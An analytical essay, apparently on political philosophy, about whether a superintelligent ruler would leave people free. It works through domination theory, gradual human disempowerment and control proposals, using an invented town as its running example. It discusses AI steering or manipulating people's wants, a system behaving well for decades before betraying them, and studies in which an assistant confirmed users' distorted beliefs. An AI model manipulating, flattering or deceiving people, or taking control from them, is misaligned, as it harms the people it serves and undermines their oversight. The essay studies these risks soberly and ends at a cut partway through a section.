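If nothing else differs, Carter and Kramer have to say that people are freest under the sovereign, while Pettit would say they are free only under the council.

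Carter noted in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* (2008) that two definitions of freedom may give the same result in ordinary cases either because they describe the same thing or because they describe different things that usually occur together. The two definitions give different results for the sovereign in the table. Anyone who thinks its subjects still lack something must think that domination is bad apart from the interference it makes likely.

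Republican philosophers think people are free only if interference with their choices is impossible, not just improbable. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a generous husband would hardly ever restrict his wife, but he still dominates her if their society would let him do so. Read literally, this standard makes everyone unfree, because a stranger could always stab a passer-by. Republicans therefore say that nobody must be able to interfere with impunity. Critics ask how many attackers have to face prosecution before people on a street count as free, and they point out that even certain punishment doesn't prevent every attack.

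Critics also argue that a large enough group could overpower anybody, so the voters in the town would dominate each other too. Lovett and Pettit answered in 2018 that a group dominates only if its members know each other's intentions and have an obvious way to act together. A single sovereign doesn't have to coordinate with anyone, so this answer would exempt many groups of voters from the charge of domination, but not the machine.

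Ingham and Lovett proposed another test in 2019, which asks how people would behave if everybody knew for certain that a powerful party would never interfere. If they would behave differently, the party's power dominates someone, and if nothing would change, they can ignore it. Where husbands usually control their wives, an employer who learns that one husband doesn't might offer his wife a job, but the same news would change nothing where such control is rare. In the town, the regime dominates residents now if they would respond to such certainty by, for example, no longer flattering it or hiding savings from it, but not if they already live as though their plans were permanent.

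One objection is that this test only restates the probability view, because people ignore what is unlikely enough. Another objection uses the case of a husband who has the power to keep his wife at home. She is terminally ill, deeply depressed and doesn't want to go out, so news of his good will would change nobody's behaviour, even though he still has that power. A town whose residents had stopped wanting anything the regime might refuse would pass the test in the same way.

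People would also need evidence for the figure of one in a million. They can judge a human ruler by his record and by the risks he runs if he misbehaves. A superintelligence that intended to cut everyone's plans in year 30 could behave perfectly for 29 years, so its record would be weak evidence. People would have better grounds for confidence if they could inspect the system and stop it. Those who care only about the probability of interference therefore have almost as much reason as Pettit to want checks on its power.

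One person's chance of losing their plans also doesn't show how the losses would be distributed. If each of eight billion people independently had a one-in-a-million chance of losing their plans each year, about 8,000 would lose them every year and the rest could help. If one system governs everybody, each person could face the same chance, but most likely nothing would happen for centuries, and then everyone might lose their plans at once.

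### Can a machine dominate anyone?

A landslide that blocks a road does not dominate anyone, because it has no will. Whether a machine that locks a door makes anyone unfree depends on what counts as interference by other people. Some theorists count an obstacle as interference if another person's action caused it, and they can trace the locked door back to the machine's builders. Others count it only if someone is morally responsible for it. On that view, there may be no interference if the builders took every reasonable care, unless the machine itself can be responsible.

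Sparrow doubts that a system with permanently friendly motives would count as an agent. The philosopher Morgan Luck replies in *Freedom, AI and God* (2024) that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less of an agent. A system that could never want to harm people could still make decisions about their lives.

Luck's main argument compares the system with God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could interfere with anyone, and no human could contest his decisions or remove him from power. If that amounts to domination, and domination is reason enough to want no friendly superintelligence, then people should also hope that God doesn't exist. Luck thinks anyone who rejects this conclusion has to give up one of Sparrow's premises. Believers define God as perfectly good, whereas people could make a mistake in building a friendly machine.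 That difference is a reason to worry about the risk of bad treatment, which Carter and Kramer already count, but not about domination by a system that really is good.

Pettit once wrote that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures" could sustain the institutions he recommends. He was admitting how hard it is to keep human officials from abusing their power. An incorruptible administrator could help with that if citizens could still overrule it.

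### Would a binding commitment cure it?

Heitzig and Potham predict that their robot would commit to a policy in advance so that people could plan around it. This does little to reduce domination if the robot can release itself from the commitment, because people still depend on its good will.

If the system has made itself unable to block people's plans, it no longer has that power over them. Sparrow accepts that people could be free alongside a superintelligence designed so that it could not act against their interests. But he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit, and he warns that the system's fixed idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own.

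A permanent rule can itself be a kind of domination. Pettit counts interference as arbitrary when the people subject to it don't control it, even if it is for their own good. Suppose the system permanently binds itself to prevent building on a town's coast, and fifty years later all the residents want to live there. Neither the system nor the residents can change the rule. A commitment would fully answer Pettit only if it bound the system but let the people revise its terms.

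According to Pettit, the philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the real evil is subordination, or being someone's inferior. Kolodny might still object, then, because no commitment would remove the difference in ability between a superintelligence and a person. But people already live with others who are far better than they are at chess or surgery without becoming their inferiors, so the difference may not matter as long as people make the final decisions.

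### Informing, arranging and changing wants

Suppose a woman in the town is choosing between nursing and a job exploring the deep sea, and the regime would prefer her to choose nursing. It could tell her that one diver in 200 dies each year. It could put nursing at the top of her list and make her wait a month for an interview with the diving crew. Or it could surround her with films, tutors and friends that gradually made her find the sea repellent.

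Telling her the death rate for divers helps her decide, as long as the figure is true and she also hears why they love the work. A true fact that the system picks for its effect can mislead her as badly as a false one. Arranging the list relies on habit and impatience and doesn't change what she wants. Something has to come first on any list, but the regime chose to impose the month's delay. Making her dislike the sea is more serious, because afterwards she will have no reason to complain.

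John Christman's view that manipulated desires make people unfree offers a test for such cases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman who follows her family's strict religious teaching is free if she knew of other reasonable options, weighed them rationally and could really have taken them. The would-be diver passes this test if she changes her mind after talking frankly to a diver's widow. She probably fails it if the regime arranged for her to meet three widows and no retired divers, though she might never find out whether it had.

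### Adaptive preferences

People also adjust their wishes to their circumstances even when nobody intends them to. A preference is adaptive if someone holds it because of what was available, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. This can be sensible, as when a man of 60 avoids disappointment by no longer wanting to win an Olympic sprint. It is more troubling when people stop wanting things that someone else is keeping from them.

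If freedom meant being able to do what one wants, a slave could become free by wanting only what her master allows. Berlin compared giving up desires in this way to treating a wounded leg by cutting it off. Steiner and other theorists of negative liberty avoid the problem by saying that a free person can do whatever she might want, including things she doesn't want now.

A regime that judged itself by the share of wishes it fulfilled would have a reason to encourage people to adapt their wishes to what it provided. If it granted 90 of a woman's 100 wishes, it could reach 100 per cent by granting the other ten or by getting her to give them up, which might be much easier. It could also improve its score on measures that use the preferences she is likely to have, by changing what she wants. One advantage of simply counting her options is that the count doesn't depend on her wishes.

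### When a system does what people ask

Mitelut and colleagues (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that building systems to carry out people's intentions isn't enough to protect their agency. The usual definitions of a safe system rely on what people intend, or on how they would judge the results, as if the system influenced neither. But people form their intentions partly in response to the system. If it keeps steering them towards whatever is best at the moment, their wishes and options may narrow together, even though the system isn't seeking power. They may not notice, because people can still feel in control after they have lost control.

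Mitelut and colleagues simulated people who repeatedly chose among four actions. All four were equally rewarding in the long run, and their values drifted at random. An AI with a perfect model of the person's values suggested the best action and nudged its value 1/200 as strongly as the random changes did. Over 10,000 steps, the simulated people came to choose only one action. The result was similar when the AI worked from a fixed record of their original values. They also received much more reward than they would have without the AI.

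Such a small push probably matters because random changes mostly cancel out, while pushes in the same direction add up. If each random change is one unit up or down, 10,000 steps typically move a value about 100 units from its starting point. A push of 1/200 of a unit in the same direction at each step moves it 50 units in that time. After 40,000 steps, each would have moved it about 200 units.

The simulation shows that choices can narrow without any bad intent, but its design makes that outcome likely. The AI raises the value of the action it suggests, which gives it more reason to suggest that action again. The other three actions are still possible, only less attractive by comparison. Similarly, if everybody in a town goes to the best restaurant, the extra business makes it better still. People lose something if they might later have wanted what the other restaurants served.

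Mitelut and colleagues would have a system separately track the goals a person can still pursue, and penalize actions that remove any of them. One reader objected that people value their agency, so a system that had learned their values would protect it anyway. The reply was that human values are flexible, and nothing in human biology sets a hard limit on how far they can erode. Mitelut and colleagues also want systems rather than humans to assess the effects on human agency, because they distrust people's judgement under a superintelligence's influence. Pettit would object that this leaves people with a guardian they don't control.

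### Prediction without steering

Mitelut and colleagues also claim that people lose power simply by becoming more predictable. Nesov (2025), in *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, rejects that idea. He argues that people still make decisions even though the physical world carries out everything they do. Agency requires influence over one's own actions, and a person can keep that influence even if something stronger foresees those actions or performs them for her. Similarly, a computer carries out every step of a program, but the program determines the result. If the computer altered a step, it would be running a different program.

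People are harder to isolate than programs, because their experiences change them. The same woman might become a nun after one childhood and a sailor after another. A superintelligence could change her so much that her decisions were no longer her own. Nesov considers every life she might lead, under every possible influence. This whole collection depends only on her, even though each life in it also depends on what happens to her. He excludes lives in which something rewrites her brain, and suggests looking at some that contain no superintelligence or "supercompetent swindlers". Her legitimate decisions are the ones she would reach in the remaining lives.

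On this account, a superintelligence can't make her decisions for her. They stop being legitimate if it helps too much, so she still has to do the thinking. A commenter on *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?* distinguished predicting a decision from steering it. A system may know exactly what someone will decide without acting to bring about the decision it prefers, and the commenter called this freedom from the system's preferences "slack". The system steers only when it also cares about the result and acts on what it knows.

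Nesov's definition doesn't specify which histories count. He would mostly leave this to the woman's own decisions within those histories, hoping the answers settle into a consistent whole. If she becomes a nun in half of them and a sailor in the rest, it isn't obvious what a system should do for her. The system would also be imagining the histories itself, and nobody could check that it had done so honestly. Nesov goes further than most people would by allowing that humanity might exist only in a superintelligence's imagination.

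### Losing practice at choosing

A reader told Nesov that a superintelligence would more likely undermine free will by leading people to defer to it instead of developing their own skills, which may include controlling short-term urges. Nesov replied that he had only been disputing the idea that people naturally become unnecessary for arranging their own influence. The two claims are compatible, because a person could make all her own decisions and still make worse ones every year.

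Not every lost skill matters. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. She can still go where she wants. Losing the ability to judge what is true, to recognize what matters to her or to act on it would matter, because she needs these abilities to use her other options well, including the option of turning the system off. She may also need to practise them on decisions that can go wrong, and a system that caught every mistake in advance would leave her no such decisions.

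### Tests of 25 assistants

AI systems already differ in how much they leave to their users. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour that they think support human agency. One model wrote 500 requests for each kind, and another scored the answers, starting at ten points and deducting some for each fault.

| Behaviour | What a good answer does | Average score |
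|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, even at the cost of money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to a user who wants the model to make it | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guides a student towards an answer without giving it away | 33.5% |
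| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for missing information before answering | 24.2% |

Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall and for leaving major decisions to the user (59.5 per cent), but the lowest for respecting unusual values (25.1 per cent). Models from Elon Musk's company xAI scored 17.8 per cent on decisions and 52.0 per cent on values. A system trained only to follow instructions would have reason to go along with a user's unusual values, but not to refuse when she asks it to make a major decision for her.

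More capable models didn't reliably score higher. Three of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent for maintaining social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 models scored 12 to 24 per cent. This is a reason not to expect a superintelligence to protect people's agency just because it is intelligent. But the high scores show that developers can build models that maintain these boundaries.

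The tests used single invented messages, and the marking rules are debatable. For example, an exhausted person may have good reason to let someone else decide. When 468 people rated 900 of the answers, an individual's ratings agreed only weakly with the average of the others (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). The marking model's ratings agreed better with the human average (0.58). Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to treat the scores as a target.

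### Conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million real conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, in one week of December 2025. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own or her actions don't fit her values. These things are rarely visible in a transcript, so they mainly measured whether a conversation could lead to them. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a check, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of human ratings, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

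Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs was the most common severe problem, appearing in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for any of the problems appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development. In 0.048 per cent of all conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018 per cent, they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Although these shares are small, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

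Users usually asked for a verdict on a partner, a script for a message or confirmation of a conspiracy, and Claude supplied it. Claude rarely introduced the distortion itself. This supports the claim by Mitelut and colleagues that a system can harm people's agency by giving them what they ask for. It is much weaker evidence about a superintelligence with its own aims, because nothing in the study suggests that Claude was trying to steer users toward a particular goal.

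Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment favourably more often than average. Favourable ratings were less common than average when users had visibly acted against their values, but more common when they had adopted a distorted belief. A regime that relied on its subjects' approval could overlook their disempowerment in the same way, on a larger scale.

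The share of rated conversations that were problematic rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, because the models, the people who leave ratings and their willingness to confide in an AI may all have changed. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The results may not apply to other companies' assistants.

Observing conversations can't prove that Claude changed anyone, because people who already distrust their families may be the ones who ask Claude for confirmation. Experiments give better evidence of cause. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted the opinions expressed in the finished text. They also cite a 2025 randomized trial in which, according to its title, people readily followed an AI's personal advice but their well-being did not improve.

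None of these studies supports a forecast of how often a superintelligence would steer people. Claude's users could close the window, ask a friend or try another company's assistant, whereas people under a superintelligent regime might find that the same system had influenced everyone they asked. The signs that Sharma and colleagues looked for would also be less useful. They could detect people acting against their values mainly when users expressed regret, and most users who had adopted a distorted belief kept believing it. People whose wishes had been changed skilfully enough would feel no regret, so researchers using the same method could find the least harm where the steering had gone furthest.

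## Can individuals gain choices while humanity loses control of its direction?

A superintelligence could end self-government without changing what anyone wants. In the invented town, the new sovereign ended all eight votes on the basic rules at once. The same change could happen slowly, with the residents agreeing to each step. Suppose the system offers to manage one rule at a time. Each time the town accepts, the system uses its new authority to give every adult 68 per cent more plans.

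| Rules handed over | Plans per adult | Bits per adult | Rules still open to a vote | Rule books the town can choose among |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 256 |
| 2 | 45 | 5.5 | 6 | 64 |
| 4 | 128 | 7 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 | 362 | 8.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 1,024 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who compared only her own plans before and after each step would accept all eight offers, but their order affects what the town can undo. Suppose one of the eight votes decides whether the town may take back a rule it has handed over. If the town gives up that vote last, it can reverse any earlier step until then. If it gives up that vote third, it can no longer take back the first two rules, even though it still votes on five others.

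*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats it as a catastrophe if people lose meaningful influence over civilization's direction and have no realistic means of getting it back, even if they remain numerous and prosperous. Officials might keep their formal authority throughout.

Whether the residents have lost power depends on what power means. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales defines power roughly as anything, such as money or a useful technology, that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of aims. By that definition, every adult in the town has gained power. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), Bales also distinguishes three ways AI could disempower people: by exercising power over them, by making them less able to get what they want, or by playing the key role in determining humanity's future. The last, which Bales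 calls disenfranchisement, can happen even to people who get more of what they want every year.

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not inevitable, and to achieve them reliably. They add that talking about control makes sense only after specifying who has it and at what level. The adults have gained control over their own lives even though the town has lost control over its rules.

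### How much control is there to lose?

Some people argue that humanity can't lose control because it has never had it. In *The Choice Transition*, Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D (2024) give some support to the claim about the past. In their account, physics best explains what happened ten billion years ago, when galaxies formed. Biological evolution best explains what happened ten million years ago, and the best explanation for ten thousand years ago is largely culture. Each of these gave rise to the next without foresight. Even early culture worked mostly by imitation, so people made cheese long before they knew about bacteria.

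Humans plan ahead mainly for projects such as buildings and vaccination campaigns. Probably almost no one in the 1870s hoped that their great-great-grandchildren would live with nuclear weapons and climate change. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D argue that steering on a larger scale is hard because people don't understand the long-run effects of their actions, care more about the near future, and struggle to act together. Markets, arms races and the spread of ideas therefore determine much of humanity's direction. For example, millions of people separately decided to eat meat, and the market met their demand with factory farms that many of them find repugnant. People created laws and corporations deliberately, but these are hard to change when circumstances change.

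These obstacles limit people's control without removing it. The framing of the US constitution and the campaign to abolish slavery were deliberate attempts to change the course of history. Some such attempts succeeded to a significant extent, though all had important consequences that nobody expected.

Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D use "Choice Transition" for a process in which deliberate steering becomes the dominant force. Culture overtook evolution, which had no foresight. A farsighted agent or coalition could anticipate its possible successors and allow only those it approved of, so it might stay dominant forever. It would need enough power, an understanding of new forces as they emerged, real concern for the long term and the ability to coordinate. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D think such a transition is very likely at some point, though they allow that the world's complexity might grow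 faster than anyone's foresight.

AI could bring the transition closer by forecasting better and by negotiating agreements that people don't have time to negotiate themselves. It could also let a small group run a large territory without relying on deputies it can't trust. But AI might also delay the transition. A company today can spend some of its profits on its owners' ideals partly because its rivals can't instantly expand to take its place. If AI-run rivals could expand that quickly, companies might have to give up every aim except growth.

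A dictator or a single AI could steer humanity, but so could a democracy with well-informed voters, or many factions that kept disagreeing but were good at preventing outcomes none of them wanted.

The sceptics are therefore largely right that people have had little control over the long run. But if a machine or a small group completed the transition, everyone else would lose their present, limited influence and any chance of gaining more. C. S. Lewis similarly argued in *The Abolition of Man*, which Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D quote, that if one generation could make its descendants whatever it pleased, those descendants would be weaker than the people before them, however wonderful their machines, because "we have pre-ordained how they are to use them". Lewis's objection applies equally to a democratic generation that fixed its own values for all time.

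### How people could lose influence without a takeover

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described how humanity might lose its influence without any AI trying to seize power, a process they called gradual disempowerment. Their argument starts from the idea that people influence institutions openly, when they vote or choose what to buy, and also because institutions depend on them. Whoever is in charge of an economy that runs on human labour has to keep its workers alive and reasonably cooperative.

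David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, explained the idea in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He thinks competition did more than moral progress to spread democracy, because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had better armies and more productive economies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. But slave owners needed their slaves, so being needed gives workers influence only if they can refuse to work.

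In the economy, AI would first replace workers and then the managers who decide what to produce. Sharma and colleagues expect an intermediate stage in which people without AI compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. Such a team might win because it is faster, even if its work reflects human values less faithfully. Human values could then have less influence on important work even before autonomous AIs had replaced anyone.

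A state that taxes machines has less reason to please its citizens. Suppose taxes on residents' wages supply 90 per cent of a town's revenue. If half the adults stop working, revenue falls by 45 per cent and the council has to negotiate. If those taxes supply only 1 per cent, the same strike reduces revenue by 0.5 per cent. AI systems might also draft the laws and run the government offices. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes the scenario as one that would produce an effective state without mechanisms of democratic participation.

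Machines would also produce more and more of culture. In the past, a custom that left people unable to work or feed themselves tended to die out along with the societies that adopted it. Once machines do the work, such a custom could spread without making the economy less productive.

People who lose influence in one area would normally turn to the others for protection. Workers who lose their wages can vote for a government that will tax the machines' owners. But companies that profit from replacing people can spend those profits on lobbying, and a government that depends on the same companies for revenue has less reason to resist. Citizens whom the government neglects can protest, but only if they share a grievance. If machines write most of what they read, they may come to see handing over control as progress. People could pay for writers and schools that disagreed if they still had money,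 or the state could fund them if it still answered to the people.

On this account, the town's residents wouldn't keep their 1,024 plans. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" (quoted by Chin and colleagues), and someone without resources has few options. Individual choice would grow for a time while collective control declined, but then it would decline too, as Constant feared. People could keep their choices without collective control only if something other than their usefulness kept the plans available, such as a sovereign that really was benevolent.

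### Would anyone still be in control?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence in this way but doubts that everybody would. If machines earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If machines do earn wages, competition may push their pay down to the cost of running them, because people can quickly build more, and governments can tax anything they earn above that. The owners' spending would then determine which culture sold. People who fell for addictive entertainment would visibly do badly, and others would imitate those who were flourishing.

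Davidson also asks how the people at the top, a few dozen leaders of countries and AI companies, would lose their power. If their AIs were truthful, the leaders could ask whether they were about to lose everything through their rivalry, and there would be few enough of them to agree to stop competing. He guesses that a future in which AI is technically aligned but all humans lose power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

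This is a good objection to the claim that nobody would be in charge. But if thirty people decided humanity's direction, the other eight billion would lose nearly as much control as they would to a machine.

A defender of the original argument could also reply that ownership may become a formality. British officials collect taxes in the King's name, but the King doesn't decide how to spend them. The owner of a company that nobody could understand or run without AI might be in a similar position. The comparison isn't perfect, because English kings lost power partly by force, as when Parliament fought Charles I and had him beheaded.

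Davidson's argument about culture assumes that buyers know what they want before culture influences them. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture forms the preferences people use to judge it. People can recognize an economic loss, but someone whose tastes have changed feels only that she wants different things. The paper concludes that consumer boycotts, public consultations and elections can't be enough to protect people from this change. The argument is plausible but overstated. Most cultures produce their own critics, and people can compare their lives with those described in old books or with those of a different community. Those comparisons would become less useful if the same few AI systems shaped every community and explained all the old books.

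Davidson tried to construct the best version of the scenario and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. People gain an advantage by using AIs that don't seek power but don't entirely serve human interests. To justify using them, people come to believe that an AI is entitled to pursue its own projects, or that nothing 20 years away matters much. They choose assistants that play down the danger. A minority see what is happening and keep some of their wealth, but they dislike the technology and use less of it, so their share shrinks.

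Jedlička objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. Real societies also contain feedback that slows a change down, because people notice it, argue about what it means and organize against it. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to an open door that people can decide not to walk through. Jedlička also thinks the most serious disruptions may come from people expecting superintelligence, before anyone has built it. Even inaccurate expectations can have large effects, as when customers ruin a sound bank because they believe it is about to fail. OpenAI's November 2026 statement on human control shows a predicted danger affecting what a company says, though perhaps not yet what it does.

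His objection is a reason to think a quiet, steady decline is less likely, but it doesn't show that the resistance would win. For one thing, the resistance might come too late. Davidson thinks society can wait, because a gradual process will be easier to understand once it has begun. But a strike is most effective while employers still need workers, and they may no longer need them by the time the evidence is clear.

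### One person's influence

Even in a working democracy, each person has very little influence over the result. This helps to explain why people might give theirs up.

With three voters, one of them decides the result if the other two disagree. If every vote is a coin toss, that happens half the time. With more voters, an even split among the others becomes rarer, and for a large number of voters, N,

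chance of deciding the vote ≈ √(2 ÷ (πN))

In the town of 1,000 adults, each adult has a 2.5 per cent chance of deciding any one vote, and about an 18 per cent chance of deciding at least one rule over the eight votes. In a vote among eight billion people, the chance is about nine in a million. A hundred times as many voters make the chance only ten times smaller.

These chances are not shares of the town's control, because the town as a whole decides every vote, however many people could have changed the result alone. With one more adult in the town, there are 1,001 voters and ties are impossible. If everyone votes by coin toss, the margin is more than one vote about 95 per cent of the time, and nobody could have changed the result alone. In the other 5 per cent, the result is 501 to 500, and each of the 501 winners could have changed it.

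Real voters don't toss coins, and the assumption makes an enormous difference.

| How the others vote | Chance of deciding: 1,000 people | Chance of deciding: 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Each tosses a fair coin | 2.5% | 9 in a million |
| Each has a 55% chance of voting yes | 1 in 6,000 | Practically zero |
| Each has the same chance of voting yes, which could be anything from 40% to 60% | 0.5% | 1 in 1.6 billion |

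The last row is the most realistic of the three, because people usually have a rough idea of how a vote will go but don't know exactly. It still leaves out that friends and relatives tend to vote alike, and that courts and officials can block or change a vote's effects. It also leaves out persuasion, and someone who persuades a hundred neighbours has far more influence than her own ballot gives her.

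Suppose a company offers each adult in the town a private benefit worth 5 if she permanently signs her vote over to its AI. If more than half sign, the town loses its self-government, which is worth 100 to each adult. The table gives a 0.5 per cent chance that her signature decides the outcome, so signing brings her an expected loss of 0.5 and a certain gain of 5. She should sign if she considers only herself. If everyone reasons this way, each adult gains 5 and loses 100.

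A referendum on the same bargain would probably fail. A voter who cast the deciding vote for it would impose it on everybody, leaving herself with a net loss of 95. The risk is greatest when people give up their influence separately, perhaps by letting an assistant fill in the ballot or by no longer following public affairs, and nobody asks them whether they want the combined result.

The calculation also changes if she cares about other people. When she counts the loss to all 1,000 adults, the expected loss from signing rises to 500, a hundred times her benefit. That figure would be the same in a world of eight billion, because her chance of making the difference shrinks in proportion as the number of people affected grows. A tiny chance of deciding the outcome is therefore no reason for a public-spirited person to give up her vote. But if she thought the town governed itself badly and the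 AI would do much better, the same calculation would favor signing.

### Causing, stopping and being followed

Voting usually lets people cause an outcome or stop it, and the outcome usually follows their reasons. Each of these three things can exist without the others.

People who buy meat cause factory farming, even if they find it repugnant, so they affect their society's direction without deciding it. The residents of a town that can switch off its governing AI system are in the opposite position. The system might make every decision for a hundred years without their input, but each decision would stand only because they allowed it to.

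The ability to stop a system can be worth having even if the system makes far fewer mistakes than people do. Suppose a society faces one major decision a year for 1,000 years. Voters get one in ten wrong and reverse each mistake after four years, so they make 100 mistakes and the time spent under them adds up to 400 years. A sovereign that nobody can overrule gets one in 1,000 wrong, so on average it makes one mistake, which lasts for the remaining 500 years. The voters do slightly better, assuming that all mistakes are equally bad and that the sovereign never notices its own. A sovereign that corrected its own mistakes would do much better than the voters.

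The idea that a system can follow people's reasons even when they aren't operating it comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for such control. The "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. A weapon with nobody at the controls might satisfy this condition by holding fire when enemy soldiers surrendered, because its commander would have had a reason to do so. The "tracing" condition requires that people can always trace what the system does back to at least one human involved in its design or operation.

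Both conditions are harder to apply to a whole society than to a weapon. A weapon can follow its commander's reasons, but the residents of the town have reasons that conflict. If 501 of them want land to pass by inheritance and 499 don't, no system can follow them all. Tracing would be too easy to satisfy. Every act of the sovereign might lead back to an engineer who died a century earlier, so the living would know whom to blame but have no influence over what the sovereign does.

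| | Do people cause the result? | Can they stop it? | Does it follow their reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory farming | Yes | Only by acting together | Not for those who find it repugnant |
| The town's votes | Yes | Yes | For the majority |
| A system with an off switch | Hardly at all | Yes | That depends on the system |
| A sovereign that follows human values | Only through their values | No | Yes |

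### If the regime followed human values perfectly

Suppose the town's sovereign always enacts the rules its residents would favour after careful reflection, and changes them whenever the residents' considered values change. Is the town still an agent, or only a place where things go as its people would wish?

The town is arguably an agent because its rules still depend on what its residents care about. If they cared more about open countryside, there would be more of it. Similarly, a taxi passenger determines where the car goes without driving it. Davidson thinks that handing decisions to an aligned AI could increase people's effective control, since it would be more competent and less selfish than they are. He compares keeping humans in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. One objection is that good parents let a child decide more each year so that she can eventually manage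 without them, while the sovereign has no such plan for the town.

The passenger also named a destination, which the residents haven't done. Chin and colleagues count the ability to set and reset goals as part of control. The sovereign works out the town's goals from the residents' values, so they never have to set any. They could still hold a meeting, but it wouldn't give them control, because the sovereign would enact the same rules whatever they decided.

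People's values may also leave a question open. Suppose the town could build a city in orbit, and each resident could reflect carefully and reasonably come down on either side. The sovereign would then have no answer to follow, so it would have to toss a coin or use a preference of its own. If the residents argued about it and voted, they would be making an answer rather than discovering one that already existed, and they would become a town that had chosen to go into space or to stay where it was. Many decisions about humanity's long-term future could be like this, because nobody has had occasion to form a settled view about them.

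The sovereign may also have shaped the values it follows, for example through the town's schools and films. Following people's values is evidence of their influence only to the extent that those values come from sources the sovereign doesn't control.

Suppose next that the residents vote 900 to 100 for a rule that the sovereign correctly predicts they will regret. If the sovereign carries out the vote, it is following their decisions, and the town is an agent in the ordinary sense, with an unusually capable administrator. If it overrules them, it is following their values, and they are well looked after but no longer govern themselves. The two policies give the same result whenever people vote for what they would endorse on reflection, so even a hundred years of agreement between the town's votes and its rules wouldn't show which kind of system the town had.

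The residents might choose the second kind in a free referendum. They would be exercising collective agency, much as a person can freely decide to enter a monastery and obey its abbot. But sixty years later, most of the town's adults would never have voted on the arrangement. If each generation could vote to end it, the town would still hold final authority, not the sovereign.

Some residents may believe that nothing important is missing, because governing is only a means and they already have the best possible results. Others may value deciding together for its own sake, and a sovereign that follows the residents' values has to count that value too. If most residents would still want to govern themselves after careful reflection, even if the rules were worse, a sovereign that followed their values perfectly would have to give the votes back. It could remain in power only over people who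 cared more about the results than about deciding, and it would be hard for anyone in the town to find out whether they had come to that preference independently or because of how the sovereign had brought them up.

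## Could people keep the last word over collective direction?

The residents of a town might let a superintelligence take over the town's rules one at a time and realize too late that they have no way to take back control. Several proposals are meant to prevent this, but they differ widely in how much they leave people to decide.

| Arrangement | What people decide | What the machines decide | How people could undo a decision |
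|---|---|---|---|
| Ratification | Whether to accept each basic rule | What the drafts say, and whatever the rules leave open | Vote to repeal the rule, if they may call a vote |
| Powers that lapse | Whether to renew the system's powers | Everything within those powers until the term ends | Decline to renew |
| Several regimes | How to run their own regime | Daily government in each | Change one regime while the others carry on |
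| Delay | When to settle a question, such as who may own distant stars | Nothing on that question until then | There is nothing to undo until the delay ends |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Nothing directly | What people would want if they knew more | The system should stop if it predicts that they would object |

### Ratifying the rules

In the simplest arrangement, the system drafts the basic rules and the residents accept or reject them. The town would keep all eight of its votes and get better drafts than its council could write. But whoever writes the proposal has a good deal of power over the outcome. Suppose there is no inheritance tax, every resident wants one of 20 per cent, and the system wants 40. If the system proposes 39 and residents vote for whichever rate is closer to the one they want, they all vote yes, because 39 is 19 points from 20 and zero is 20 points away. The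 system then gets a rate within one point of the one it wanted, even though the residents had the last word.

People would do better if they could amend the draft or choose among drafts from rival systems. In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill recommends voting methods that collect more information than a vote for a single option. One is approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable. AI could also explain the issues to voters and simulate a new procedure before an institution adopts it. MacAskill expects resistance, because any change in how people vote changes the balance of power.

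A right to reject new rules doesn't let residents repeal old ones. If the system alone can put proposals to a vote, a rule that the town accepted forty years ago stands until the system reopens it. Residents therefore also need the right to call a vote themselves.

### Powers that lapse

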